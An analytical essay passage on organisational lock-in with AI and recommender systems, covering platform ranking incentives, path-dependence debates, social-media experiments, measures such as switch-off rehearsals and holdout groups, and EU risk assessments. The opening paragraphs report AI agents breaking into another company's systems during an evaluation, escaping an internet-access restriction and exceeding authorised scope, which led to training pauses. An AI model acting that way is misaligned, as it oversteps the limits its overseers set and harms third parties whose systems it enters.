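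People still decide what to build and check the result, so writing 80% of the code is not the same as doing 80% of the work. Nor would losing Claude necessarily leave the company with 20% of its capacity. Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all of its code less than two years earlier, and most of those still there could presumably do so again, though more slowly. But they would have to maintain much more code, including a great deal that none of them wrote, and newer colleagues may never have worked without Claude. The longer this continues, the less useful the company's experience from early 2025 becomes for judging what it could do without Claude now.

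OpenAI has come closer to a real test. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning used to train its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after incidents of its own.

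On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

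The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can delay its next model by weeks, at some cost, while competitors carry on. That counts against the idea that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. But OpenAI was under less pressure than it might have been because it could keep selling its existing models, and it even began to release GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses.

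The pauses are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI could work without AI. Pausing the training of a new model doesn't stop engineers from writing code with an older one. The September pause went further because, as worded, it covered tool use by the most capable models, and a model needs tools to work as a coding agent. But staff could presumably switch to less capable models, and OpenAI has not published how much its output fell. The company was also reacting to break-ins and escapes, which are sudden and embarrassing. If its engineers slowly lost their skills, no comparable event would prompt it to stop.

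The August pauses ended within weeks. The September pause has no fixed end, because OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and the pause still appeared to be in force in early October 2026. A company loses little revenue or staff skill in two weeks without training a new model. If the September pause lasts for months, OpenAI may start to lose customers to competitors with newer models. Whether it then continues the pause or ends it under that pressure will be a much better measure of how dependent it is.

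## Telling lock-in from unwillingness to change

Managers who say they can't change a harmful system may be right, or they may simply not want the loss. A platform that is locked in needs a way to move together with others, while one that is only unwilling needs a reason to act. Four questions, asked in order, help to tell the two apart:

1. Does anyone know of a better state that is feasible?
2. Would both sides gain by moving there together?
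3. Would each side lose heavily by moving alone?
4. Has anyone in a similar position moved alone and survived?

If nobody knows of a better state, the next step is to look for one by experiment. If one side would lose even from a joint move, bringing the two sides together won't help, and somebody has to deter the harm with a tax, legal liability or a ban. If one side could move alone without losing much, its managers can make the change or a regulator can order it. A joint move is the natural remedy only when the answer to all of the first three questions is yes. Even then, a case where one side moved alone and did well would suggest that the feared loss is bearable.

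The lack of a precedent for giving something up proves little about whether a company is locked in, because a company that expects a heavy loss won't try. A precedent also proves little if the company that survived hardly needed what it gave up.

The second question is stricter than the working definition of co-evolutionary lock-in, which requires only that both sides can still get what they reasonably need in the better state. A company that would get what it needs but earn less than before will resist the move.

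### When both sides prefer the harmful state

In the game between a platform and its creators, each side got 10 under engagement ranking and would have got 11 if both had moved to quality. Suppose quality gives each side only 9 and nothing else changes. The quality state is still stable, because the platform would fall from 9 to 7 if it alone went back to engagement, and the creators would fall from 9 to 5 if they alone did. But both sides prefer engagement, so if a mediator brought them together, they would agree to stay with it. If they had started at quality, they would agree to leave it.

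Now suppose that engagement ranking also leaves people outside the platform 3 points a year worse off, perhaps through angrier politics. Counting everybody, the engagement state is worth 20 − 3 = 17 points and the quality state 18, but the platform and its creators still gain 2 points between them by staying with engagement ranking. The harm to outsiders is an externality, and the usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for that harm. If outsiders lost only 1 point, switching to the quality state would lower the total from 19 to 18, so a regulator needs to know roughly how large the harm is.

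The same platform can be both unwilling to change and locked in. Suppose a regulator charges it 3 points a year for ranking by engagement, the full amount of the harm. The platform now gets 7 points a year by staying and would get 9 in the quality state, so it would prefer the quality state. But if it moves alone, it gets only 6 in the first year because the creators haven't adapted yet. A manager who looks only one year ahead would keep the ranking and pay the charge. A manager who expects the creators to adapt after a year would move, losing 1 point in the first year and gaining 2 in every later year. The charge would have to exceed 4 points for moving to be better than staying in the first year too.

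### Economists who doubt that lock-in is common

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that harmful lock-in is rare. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but they do no harm. Somebody who once parted their hair on the left for no reason may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
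- **Second degree:** people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- **Third degree:** people know of a better option and have a feasible way to reach it, and still don't take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is an error that somebody could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that other economists find evidence for the weaker kinds and then draw conclusions that only the third degree would support. The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. Evidence that publishers changed their posts to suit Facebook's ranking shows that the ranking had lasting effects, but not that a better arrangement was feasible.

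They expect remediable errors to be rare because anyone who knows of a better state can profit by bringing it about. If firms would all do better in one town than in another, a landowner in the better town can offer the first arrivals cheap space and recover the money from later rents. The owner of a patent or a technical standard can do much the same. In the original game, a platform that moved first would lose 4 points in the mismatched year, and its creators would lose 5. After that, they would gain a combined 2 points a year. An investor who could collect the whole gain could pay both sides to move and recover the 9 points in four and a half years.

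Video recorders are their main example of a market where the early leader lost. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines then arrived with a larger cassette and a longer playing time, and within months they were outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Sydow and colleagues attribute VHS's success to Matsushita's deal with the film studios, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis think buyers wanted longer recordings. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, even a modest advantage was enough to overcome a head start.

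Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) also disputed the story of the QWERTY keyboard. *The Fable of the Keys* found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout. David had relied on the Navy's wartime experiments, but Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* relays the objection that Dvorak apparently helped to oversee them. A 1956 government study concluded against switching, though Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about the man who ran it.

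In the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak typists were 2.3% to 6.2% faster than QWERTY typists. With a 5% gain, somebody who types for 40 hours a week would save about two hours a week. If retraining took 100 hours, they would recover that time in about a year, but somebody who types for four hours a week would need about ten years. QWERTY may therefore have survived mainly because the alternative isn't much better.

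The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, one of the sceptics, asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied that this argument is circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures, which is the point in dispute. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what everybody else already uses, can differ from the best choice for all firms together.

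The platform game supports David on this point, because a short-sighted platform turns down a move that would benefit both sides. *Path Dependence* describes a similar problem with railways, where a company that had built its line was reluctant to change the gauge unless neighbouring lines did too.

David also objected to requiring critics of a market outcome to prove that it caused a large loss. Where there are increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win, so he put the burden of proof on those who say it did. Comparing keyboards today misses anything typists lost during the decades of manual typewriters. He thought economists could usefully study path dependence whether or not the outcome was inefficient.

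Neither presumption is enough to decide a case about a particular platform. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a claim of harmful lock-in has to name a feasible alternative and account for the cost of switching to it. But their argument depends on someone knowing what the alternative is worth and being able to profit from it. Usually only the company can run the tests needed to measure that value, and people who would benefit from calmer politics have no practical way to pay for it. It seems fair to ask critics to name a specific alternative, and to ask the company, which has the data, to show what adopting it would cost.

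### Whether users want a different feed

Platforms can rank posts by stated preference, meaning what users say they want to see, instead of by engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far the two differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every post without knowing which list it came from.

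The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less, by 0.18. Engagement therefore seems a poor guide to what people want from political posts and a reasonable guide to what they want from other posts.

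Milli and colleagues then ranked about 20 posts for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because they included fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A variant that favoured less hostile posts when the user's preferences were tied greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more from their own side. Because the ranking drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, the test can't show how it would work across a whole platform.

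A ranking that users prefer might also suit the company. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 content-ranking experts, covering seven major platforms, agreed that using survey answers about individual posts can help retain users. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and co-authors, in which moving politically hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes stated preferences harder to predict. Companies that sell advertising also have a reason to avoid any ranking that shortens visits.

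### What happened when researchers removed the algorithm

The largest test of a different feed took place during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Klepper (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *‘It’s not simple’*, that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead.

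The chronological feed was not clearly better. On Facebook it had less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms it had more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months the users' political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party, had not changed significantly.

A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, concluded that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

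That conclusion goes further than the experiments allow. They changed the feed for some users while publishers and politicians kept writing for the old ranking. If a ranking does harm by changing what people post, as the European parties complained to Facebook's researchers, both groups in the experiment would have seen those posts. Milli and colleagues make this objection and add that users choose whom to follow partly based on what an algorithm has shown them. So a chronological feed can still contain much of what the algorithm introduced.

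An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) found signs of this. Germain Gauthier and his co-authors reported in 2026 that users who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, while those who switched the other way didn't move back. People had begun to follow conservative activists while using the algorithm, and they kept following them afterwards. Turning off an algorithm may therefore not undo its effects, and researchers who only turn it off could wrongly conclude that it never had any.

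Chhandak Bagchi and co-authors pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual during part of the experiment. The original researchers had already acknowledged that a study lasting a few months around one election couldn't reveal effects that had built up over years.

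The fall in time spent is more useful for diagnosing lock-in than the lack of change in attitudes, because it is evidence that a platform loses activity when it changes its feed and nobody else adapts, as in the mismatched year of the game. The lasting loss could be smaller than in the experiment, because creators would learn to suit the new feed. It could also be larger, because the people in the experiment still had plenty to read from users with the ordinary feed. If everybody spent less time on the platform, they would probably post less too, giving others less reason to visit.

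### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Users can also lock each other in. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms whose active users would prefer them not to exist. Each person keeps using the platform because being the only one without it would be worse.

They tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. Students said how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or how much they would pay to do so, under different conditions. The answers had consequences, because the researchers told them that a randomly chosen offer might become real. The averages for current users appear in Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*:

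| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Student needs $55 | Student needs $47 |
| The student, with other participants on campus also asked to leave | Student needs $39 | Student needs $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

An ordinary market study would report only the figure in the top row, that TikTok is worth $55 to its users. The bottom row shows that they would, on average, be $24 better off if nobody around them had it. Together the two figures imply that being the only student off TikTok is about $79 worse than being on a campus without it. For Instagram the difference is $53. These students may therefore stay on the platforms mostly to avoid being left out, rather than because they enjoy using them.

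Users differed widely around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off with a campus-wide break, and the rest would have lost by it. Asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users. A world without TikTok differs from a four-week break on one campus because users would also lose videos made by strangers. As a check, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5% of people wanted a world without it.

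Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out (76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok). A company can increase this fear through design. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that such features raise demand by making it worse to stay away, without improving the product.

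The study covers students, who may care more than older adults about what their peers are doing, and it doesn't include Facebook. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

Even so, the study gives the clearest evidence of people who would gain by moving together and lose by moving alone. The people who would gain are users, while the platform would lose, so whether "both sides" would gain depends on which sides are compared. Users could help themselves by agreeing on times without social media, and wouldn't need the company's consent. A tax would have mixed effects, because each user who left would make the platform less useful to those who stayed but ease the pressure on those who had never joined.

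### Platforms that changed alone

Large platforms have sometimes given up engagement without waiting for competitors to do the same. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. That December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

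YouTube's advertising revenue still rose from about $11 billion in 2018 to about $15 billion in 2019, though it might have risen faster without the change. But YouTube had expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos, so it was giving up a small part of its business and ranking the rest as before.

Meta went further with news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 American news organisations and found that reactions to their Facebook posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to 21 other pages, including shops, restaurants and sports leagues, rose by the same percentage. The number of Facebook users did not fall, and the news organisations posted more. The timing and the contrast with other pages make Facebook's ranking changes the most likely cause, though reactions measure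 only indirectly how many people saw a post.

Low-quality news sources lost the most in Talaga and colleagues' data, which cover reactions over several years and several changes. The earlier Wall Street Journal report that high-quality publishers had lost more views than less trusted ones seems to conflict with this, but it covered the early effects of one change. Meta ended the restrictions in January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, and reactions to news, especially from low-quality sources, rose again.

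The news cut shows that one side can depend on the other more than the other depends on it. Publishers depended on Facebook enough to keep posting while most of their audience there disappeared. Facebook lost no users overall, so it evidently depended less on publishers. People may still have spent less time there, or Meta may have lost revenue, but any loss was small enough for Meta to keep the policy for about four years. News and politics were a small part of the feed, so the cut couldn't show what Facebook would lose by ranking everything differently.

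### How far the four questions settle Facebook's case

A better state probably exists for political posts. Facebook's own surveys supported a ranking that relied less on comments and shares, and the Twitter study supports the same conclusion. For the rest of the feed, nobody outside Meta has shown that a different ranking would serve people better once everybody had adapted to it. A chronological feed seems unlikely to do so, because it let through so much untrustworthy content in 2020.

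It is still unclear whether both sides would gain from changing together. The political parties that felt trapped in negative campaigning would probably have welcomed a joint change, as would BuzzFeed. Meta might gain if users stayed longer over the years, or it might permanently earn less from advertising. If it earned less, Facebook would have an externality problem, and persuading publishers to change with it would not be enough.

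The disadvantage of changing alone is clearest for the parties and publishers, who could expect to lose reach to their rivals. Facebook would lose users' time to TikTok and YouTube, at least at first, but it sets the ranking and can expect others to adapt. The 2020 experiment suggests that the initial loss would be substantial, but it can't show how much Facebook would recover.

Facebook also survived changing its ranking objective in 2018 and cutting back news and politics from 2021. It very likely could have survived the narrower fixes that its staff proposed, such as extending the limit on downstream reshares to more subjects, so its refusal looks much more like unwillingness than lock-in. Giving up engagement across the whole feed would be a far larger step, and neither Facebook nor a comparable platform has tried it for long enough to show whether the loss would last.

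## Measuring lock-in before it is complete

Outsiders can't tell how much Facebook would lose by changing its ranking, partly because they have no record of how its dependence on engagement grew. An organisation that is adopting an AI system now can start such a record while it is still easy to leave. There is no standard way to do this. Companies already use several of the six steps below separately, but nobody appears to have tested them together. The costs given are rough guesses.

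| Step | Who does it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List what each side supplies to the other | The system's manager, front-line staff and the supplier | A few days of meetings |
| 2. Estimate the unilateral exit cost | Finance staff, with a check by someone who doesn't run the system | One or two weeks of work |
| 3. Keep a long-run holdout group | The team that runs experiments | Maintaining two versions, and some lost revenue |
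| 4. Rehearse a switch-off | Operations managers, on a date that an auditor picks | Delayed work |
| 5. Log every known harm that managers left unfixed because of a metric | The staff who proposed the fix, with an auditor keeping the log | A few hours per entry, and some legal risk |
| 6. Repeat and compare | An internal auditor or a regulator | The cost of the other steps, every year |

### What each side supplies and what leaving would cost

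Suppose an office processes applications with an AI system from an outside supplier. The supplier provides predictions, updates and a format for the records, and the office provides fees, past cases and corrections. For each item, the manager writes down who else could supply it and how long the replacement would take. If both sides would struggle to replace what they get, they have probably begun to adapt to each other. If only the office would struggle, this is ordinary dependence on a supplier.

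People tend to list what appears in contracts and forget skills and habits, so the staff who handle cases should help write the list. A manager who likes the system may also leave out possible replacements.

The second step is to estimate the unilateral exit cost, which is what one side loses if it changes while the other does not. The office and the supplier each have one. Suppose the office handles 1,000 cases a day with AI, and one trained person can handle 10 a day by hand. The office would need 100 trained people to work without the system. The table shows how many it has in successive years and what it would cost to train the rest at €20,000 each.

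| Yearly count | Staff able to work by hand | Cases they could handle per day | Fallback capacity | Cost of training the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | €0 |
| Second | 70 | 700 | 70% | €0.6 million |
| Third | 40 | 400 | 40% | €1.2 million |
| Fourth | 25 | 250 | 25% | €1.5 million |

Besides training, the exit cost includes the extra staff's pay and the work that falls behind while they learn, minus the supplier's fee the office would save. A platform can estimate its exit cost in the same way. In the game between a platform and its creators, the platform's first-year loss from moving alone rose from 4 points to 12 over eight years. Its income stayed at 10 throughout, so only an estimate of the exit cost would have revealed the change.

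The estimate should separate the loss before the other side adjusts from the loss that would remain afterwards. The people making it may have an interest in the result. A company that opposes a regulation has reason to exaggerate its exit cost, and a supplier that wants to sign a customer has reason to understate the customer's. A rival supplier's quote for moving the records is an easy way to check both claims.

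### Why short tests miss lock-in

Companies usually measure a change with an A/B test, which often lasts only a few weeks. Such a short test can make a worse product look better. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a search engine whose results were badly damaged by a bug during a test. Users made more queries because they needed more attempts to find what they wanted, so a team that counted queries would have seen an improvement. In the long run, many of those users would have switched to another search engine.

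A short test also covers only the users whom the old system has kept. People who disliked it have already left, so the test can't show whether the new version would have suited them. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, better recommendations go with more users in the long run, but during a one-period test, either average recommendation quality or user retention can improve while the other worsens.

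*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) points out that even a long-run forecast of engagement can mislead. A change may look good at first and neutral later, yet be worth less than the old version because more users left in the meantime. The paper's method follows several cohorts of users in a short test and fits a curve to each effect as it fades, to estimate both the final effect and the value lost when users leave. This saves time, but it works only if users keep adjusting along the fitted curve. Microsoft's researchers also look for signs that users are still adjusting, and *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) usually recommends a longer test when they find them.

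These methods deal with users' habits, but creators are a harder problem. Suppose the platform in the game tries quality ranking on 1% of its users. A creator who keeps making engagement content gets 10 − 5 × 0.01 = 9.95, and one who switches to quality content gets 4 + 7 × 0.01 = 4.07, so no creator will switch. The platform therefore measures only the mismatch between quality ranking and engagement content, and concludes that quality ranking costs it 40% of its income. Running the test for five years would not help, because creators would still have no reason to change.

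Companies can at least measure slow changes in habits with a holdout group, a set of users kept on an older or different version. The music service Pandora divided nearly 35 million listeners into nine groups and gave each a different amount of advertising for 21 months. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov reported in 2018 that the listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. At Google, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang found that people who had seen poor search ads gradually learned to ignore ads. They reported in 2015 that the company had used this work to halve the advertising in its mobile search.

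Both results concern advertising. The result that would matter most for judging lock-in is a comparable one for changing a platform's whole ranking objective, which no platform appears to have published.

Holding out a small group is usually affordable. If a change raises revenue by 5% and the platform keeps 1% of its users on the old version, it gives up about 0.05% of its revenue, plus the cost of the engineers' time. But the comparison becomes less reliable every year. The holdout group sees posts that creators made to suit everyone else's ranking, and its least satisfied members leave. If the developer retrains the old model on data from all users, that model changes too.

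A platform could avoid the problem with creators by changing the ranking for a whole country or language, so that local creators have a reason to adapt. Facebook already varied its ranking by country in 2018. But a platform has few countries to compare, and an election or a recession in one of them could easily hide the effect of the ranking.

Managers can also game a holdout by ending it when the result is unwelcome, or by picking the most flattering of many measures afterwards. To prevent this, they should fix its length and its main measures in advance and let someone outside the product team decide whether to stop early.

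### Rehearsing a switch-off

In the fourth step, the office switches the AI system off for a day and counts how many cases its staff can finish. This measures fallback capacity directly, whereas a list of trained people gives only an estimate.

Suppose 35% of the office's cases are urgent, for example because the applicants need the money for rent. The office then needs a fallback capacity of at least 35%, or 350 cases a day. Capacity was 40% at the third count and 25% at the fourth, so it fell below the minimum between them. By the fourth count, each day of an outage would leave 100 urgent cases undone. Monitoring output would not have revealed this, because output never fell in those years.

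The office has to act long before its fallback capacity reaches the limit, because training takes time. If capacity falls steadily between counts, it reaches the 35% limit four months after the third count. If a new person needs 18 months to learn the work, the office would have to start training them two months before the second count, when capacity is still 75%.

Counting trained staff may also overstate how much work they can do. If the 40 people on the third list are out of practice and each finish only 8 cases a day, they complete 320 cases instead of 400, and the office is already below its limit. A rehearsal would reveal this a year before the fourth count.

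Going by the third count, a full day without AI would leave about 600 cases unfinished. If the system can process 100 more cases a day than usual, the office needs six working days to catch up. The office can keep the system on standby for urgent cases that staff don't reach. A smaller test would be to give ten people 100 randomly chosen cases to do by hand. This would measure their speed, but not whether the whole office could open its records and make payments while the system was down.

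An auditor should pick the date of an AI outage rehearsal and keep it from managers, who could otherwise choose a quiet day or bring in veterans. Staff may also quietly use another AI tool, as some programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. Even if nobody cheats, a one-day rehearsal is a poor guide to an outage of several weeks, because people can work overtime and put off other duties for a day.

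Some organisations get a rehearsal without planning one, as the Polish colonoscopy centres did on the days when their software was off.

### Recording the fixes that managers refuse

The fifth step covers harms that the organisation already knows about. Each log entry describes the harm, the proposed fix, the metric that the fix would have lowered and by how much, and who refused the fix. Stepanov's proposal on reshares at Facebook and the proposal for default break reminders at Instagram would both have been entries.

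The most useful information in the log is the size of the loss that led a company to refuse each fix. Suppose a company refuses a fix because it would cut engagement by 2%, and two years later refuses an equally effective one that would cut it by 0.3%. Its tolerance for losses has shrunk, perhaps because more of its targets and contracts now depend on engagement. Another possible explanation is that new managers care less about the harm, so the log should also record the reasons managers give for each refusal.

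Refusing a fix can be the right decision, because some fixes don't work and others, such as Facebook's chronological feed, can create a different harm. Whoever keeps the log therefore needs the test results as well as the proposer's account of them.

Staff can make the log look better by proposing fewer fixes. Suppose they propose 20 fixes in one year and managers refuse 5 of them because of a metric. The next year they propose 8, and managers refuse 2 for the same reason. Refusals fall from 5 to 2 and the refusal rate stays at 25%, but staff may have given up on 12 other ideas. Volichenko's team at Instagram, for example, never asked for default protections for all teenagers. An auditor can ask staff in confidence which fixes they never proposed.

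Legal risk is the main reason to expect companies to resist keeping the log. A list of known harms, with the company's reasons for not fixing them, would be valuable to any plaintiff. A company that fears this may keep its log vague or not keep one. A regulator could reduce the temptation by making the log compulsory, so that keeping one would not put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors.

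### Comparing years and looking for early warnings

The sixth step is to repeat the others at least once a year and after any large change to the system. A decline in fallback capacity is weak evidence of lock-in by itself, since a cheap replacement supplier may be available. The evidence is stronger if both sides' exit costs are rising and managers are refusing losses they would once have accepted. A regulator comparing many organisations would also want to know whether they were all increasingly relying on the same few systems.

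Figures from different years can be compared only if they use the same definitions. An office could keep its reported fallback capacity at 70% by starting to count anyone who has taken a half-day course as able to work by hand. The auditor should recalculate earlier years whenever a definition changes, which is possible only if the office has kept the underlying data.

Yearly counts can miss a fast change. Ecologists and climate scientists have instead looked at a system's ordinary fluctuations for signs that it is nearing a tipping point, a threshold where it suddenly shifts to a different state. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many kinds of system may give similar signals as they approach a tipping point. The best-known signal is slower recovery from shocks, because the forces that return the system to normal weaken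 near the threshold.

Suppose an outage leaves an office with 100 extra unfinished cases, and half of that backlog carries over each week. The backlog is 50 after one week and 25 after two, so its half-life is one week. If the share carried over rises to 0.9, the backlog is 90 after one week and 81 after two, and the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 weeks.

New shocks would also add to what remains of earlier ones. For a carried-over share φ, the variance of the backlog is proportional to 1 / (1 − φ²), so the same random shocks would produce about four times as much variance when φ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. An analyst could therefore look for rising variance as well as slower recovery. But small changes are hard to detect. With a year of weekly figures, an estimate of φ = 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so an apparent rise to 0.6 could easily be chance.

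The method has worked in at least one deliberate test. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found slower recovery before eight abrupt shifts in the ancient climate. This evidence is weaker because they chose periods in which a shift had happened, and the same slowing might occur when no shift follows.

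The signals have failed elsewhere. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that slower recovery in hive temperature gave no usable warning that bee colonies would collapse. It cites *False alarms*, which describes signals that wrongly predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. Research cited in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) found collapses without warning in some ecological models, and warnings before non-catastrophic changes.

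The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) notes that a system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, and that conventional signals often miss this. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that drives a faster one. Once the slow system starts to tip, the warning for the faster one may last only about as long as that tipping takes, even if the original pressure built up much more slowly. An office could get similarly short warning if its industry adopted AI gradually and its last supplier of trained staff then closed within months.

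There seem to be no published tests of these statistics on systems of people and AI. They are also harder to interpret for lock-in than for most tipping points, because slower recovery is a sign that a state is becoming less stable, whereas lock-in makes a state more stable. If a platform briefly tries another ranking several times, and its creators return to their old style faster after each trial, the faster recovery looks healthy even though lock-in may be getting worse. Slower recovery could be a useful sign earlier, while an office can still work by hand but takes longer to catch up after each outage. It would be a reason to hold a rehearsal sooner, but not proof that the office was locked in.

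### What EU risk assessments ask for and have revealed

The European Union already requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks that their services create for the public, including risks from their algorithms. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the Digital Services Act, requires an assessment every year and before a platform introduces a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act applies its strictest rules, including this one, to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

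According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Act requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems when they assess risks, and to keep the supporting documents for at least three years. One reason, given in Prighter's *Recital 85*, is that later assessments should build on earlier ones and show how the risks evolve. The documents include data on how the company tested its algorithms, and the European Commission can ask to see them. The Commission could therefore find tests of fixes that a company rejected, even though companies don't have to publish a list of such fixes.

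However, three years is a short time for tracking lock-in. The first platforms had to finish their first assessments by 25 August 2023, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*. Unless some other duty applied, they could discard the supporting documents from late August 2026. The office in the example could discard its first count at about the time it made its fourth.

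The published reports have so far been of little use for measuring dependence. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that they largely neglected platform design and were vague about their data and methods. Civil society groups quoted by Euronews (2025) similarly complained that many reports concentrated on removing bad content and did not examine whether design choices "driven by engagement metrics" were a root cause of harm.

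After three rounds of risk assessments, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) saw some progress but still found irrelevant metrics and unsupported claims in reports that often ran to more than 100 pages, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. ECNL (2026) asked whether the assessments were mere "check box" exercises. Comparing years is also difficult because the platforms host the reports themselves, and Open Terms Archive points out that outsiders had no way to verify whether a company had edited a report after publication. The archive has begun to track the reports.

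Repeating the assessments has nevertheless produced one clear result that a single assessment could not have. In December 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reported that Meta had named these advertisements as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and that the Commission said the risk had stayed largely the same throughout.

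Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves out how many scam ads stayed up. A risk that persists for four years doesn't prove lock-in either, because scammers adapt to each new filter and Meta may have been unwilling to spend more or lose advertising revenue. Answering the four questions for telling lock-in from unwillingness would require evidence on what better checks would have cost.

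The Commission has also begun to question engagement-driven design. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's endless feed could put users into "autopilot mode", and suggested that the company change the app's design. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the EU told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). If TikTok does so across the EU, researchers could observe how creators and users across a whole market adjust to the new feed, which a test on 1% of users cannot show.

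*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google's 2026 assessments added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply to it from January 2027 (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*). These duties cover risks to users' mental well-being, so OpenAI will have to consider emotional reliance on its models. But Article 34 doesn't require it to estimate what it would lose by making the models less agreeable, or how many users that change would distress. OpenAI could estimate both from its experience with GPT-4o, and estimates from 2027 would give later assessments a baseline.

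## Keeping a way out while dependence is still low

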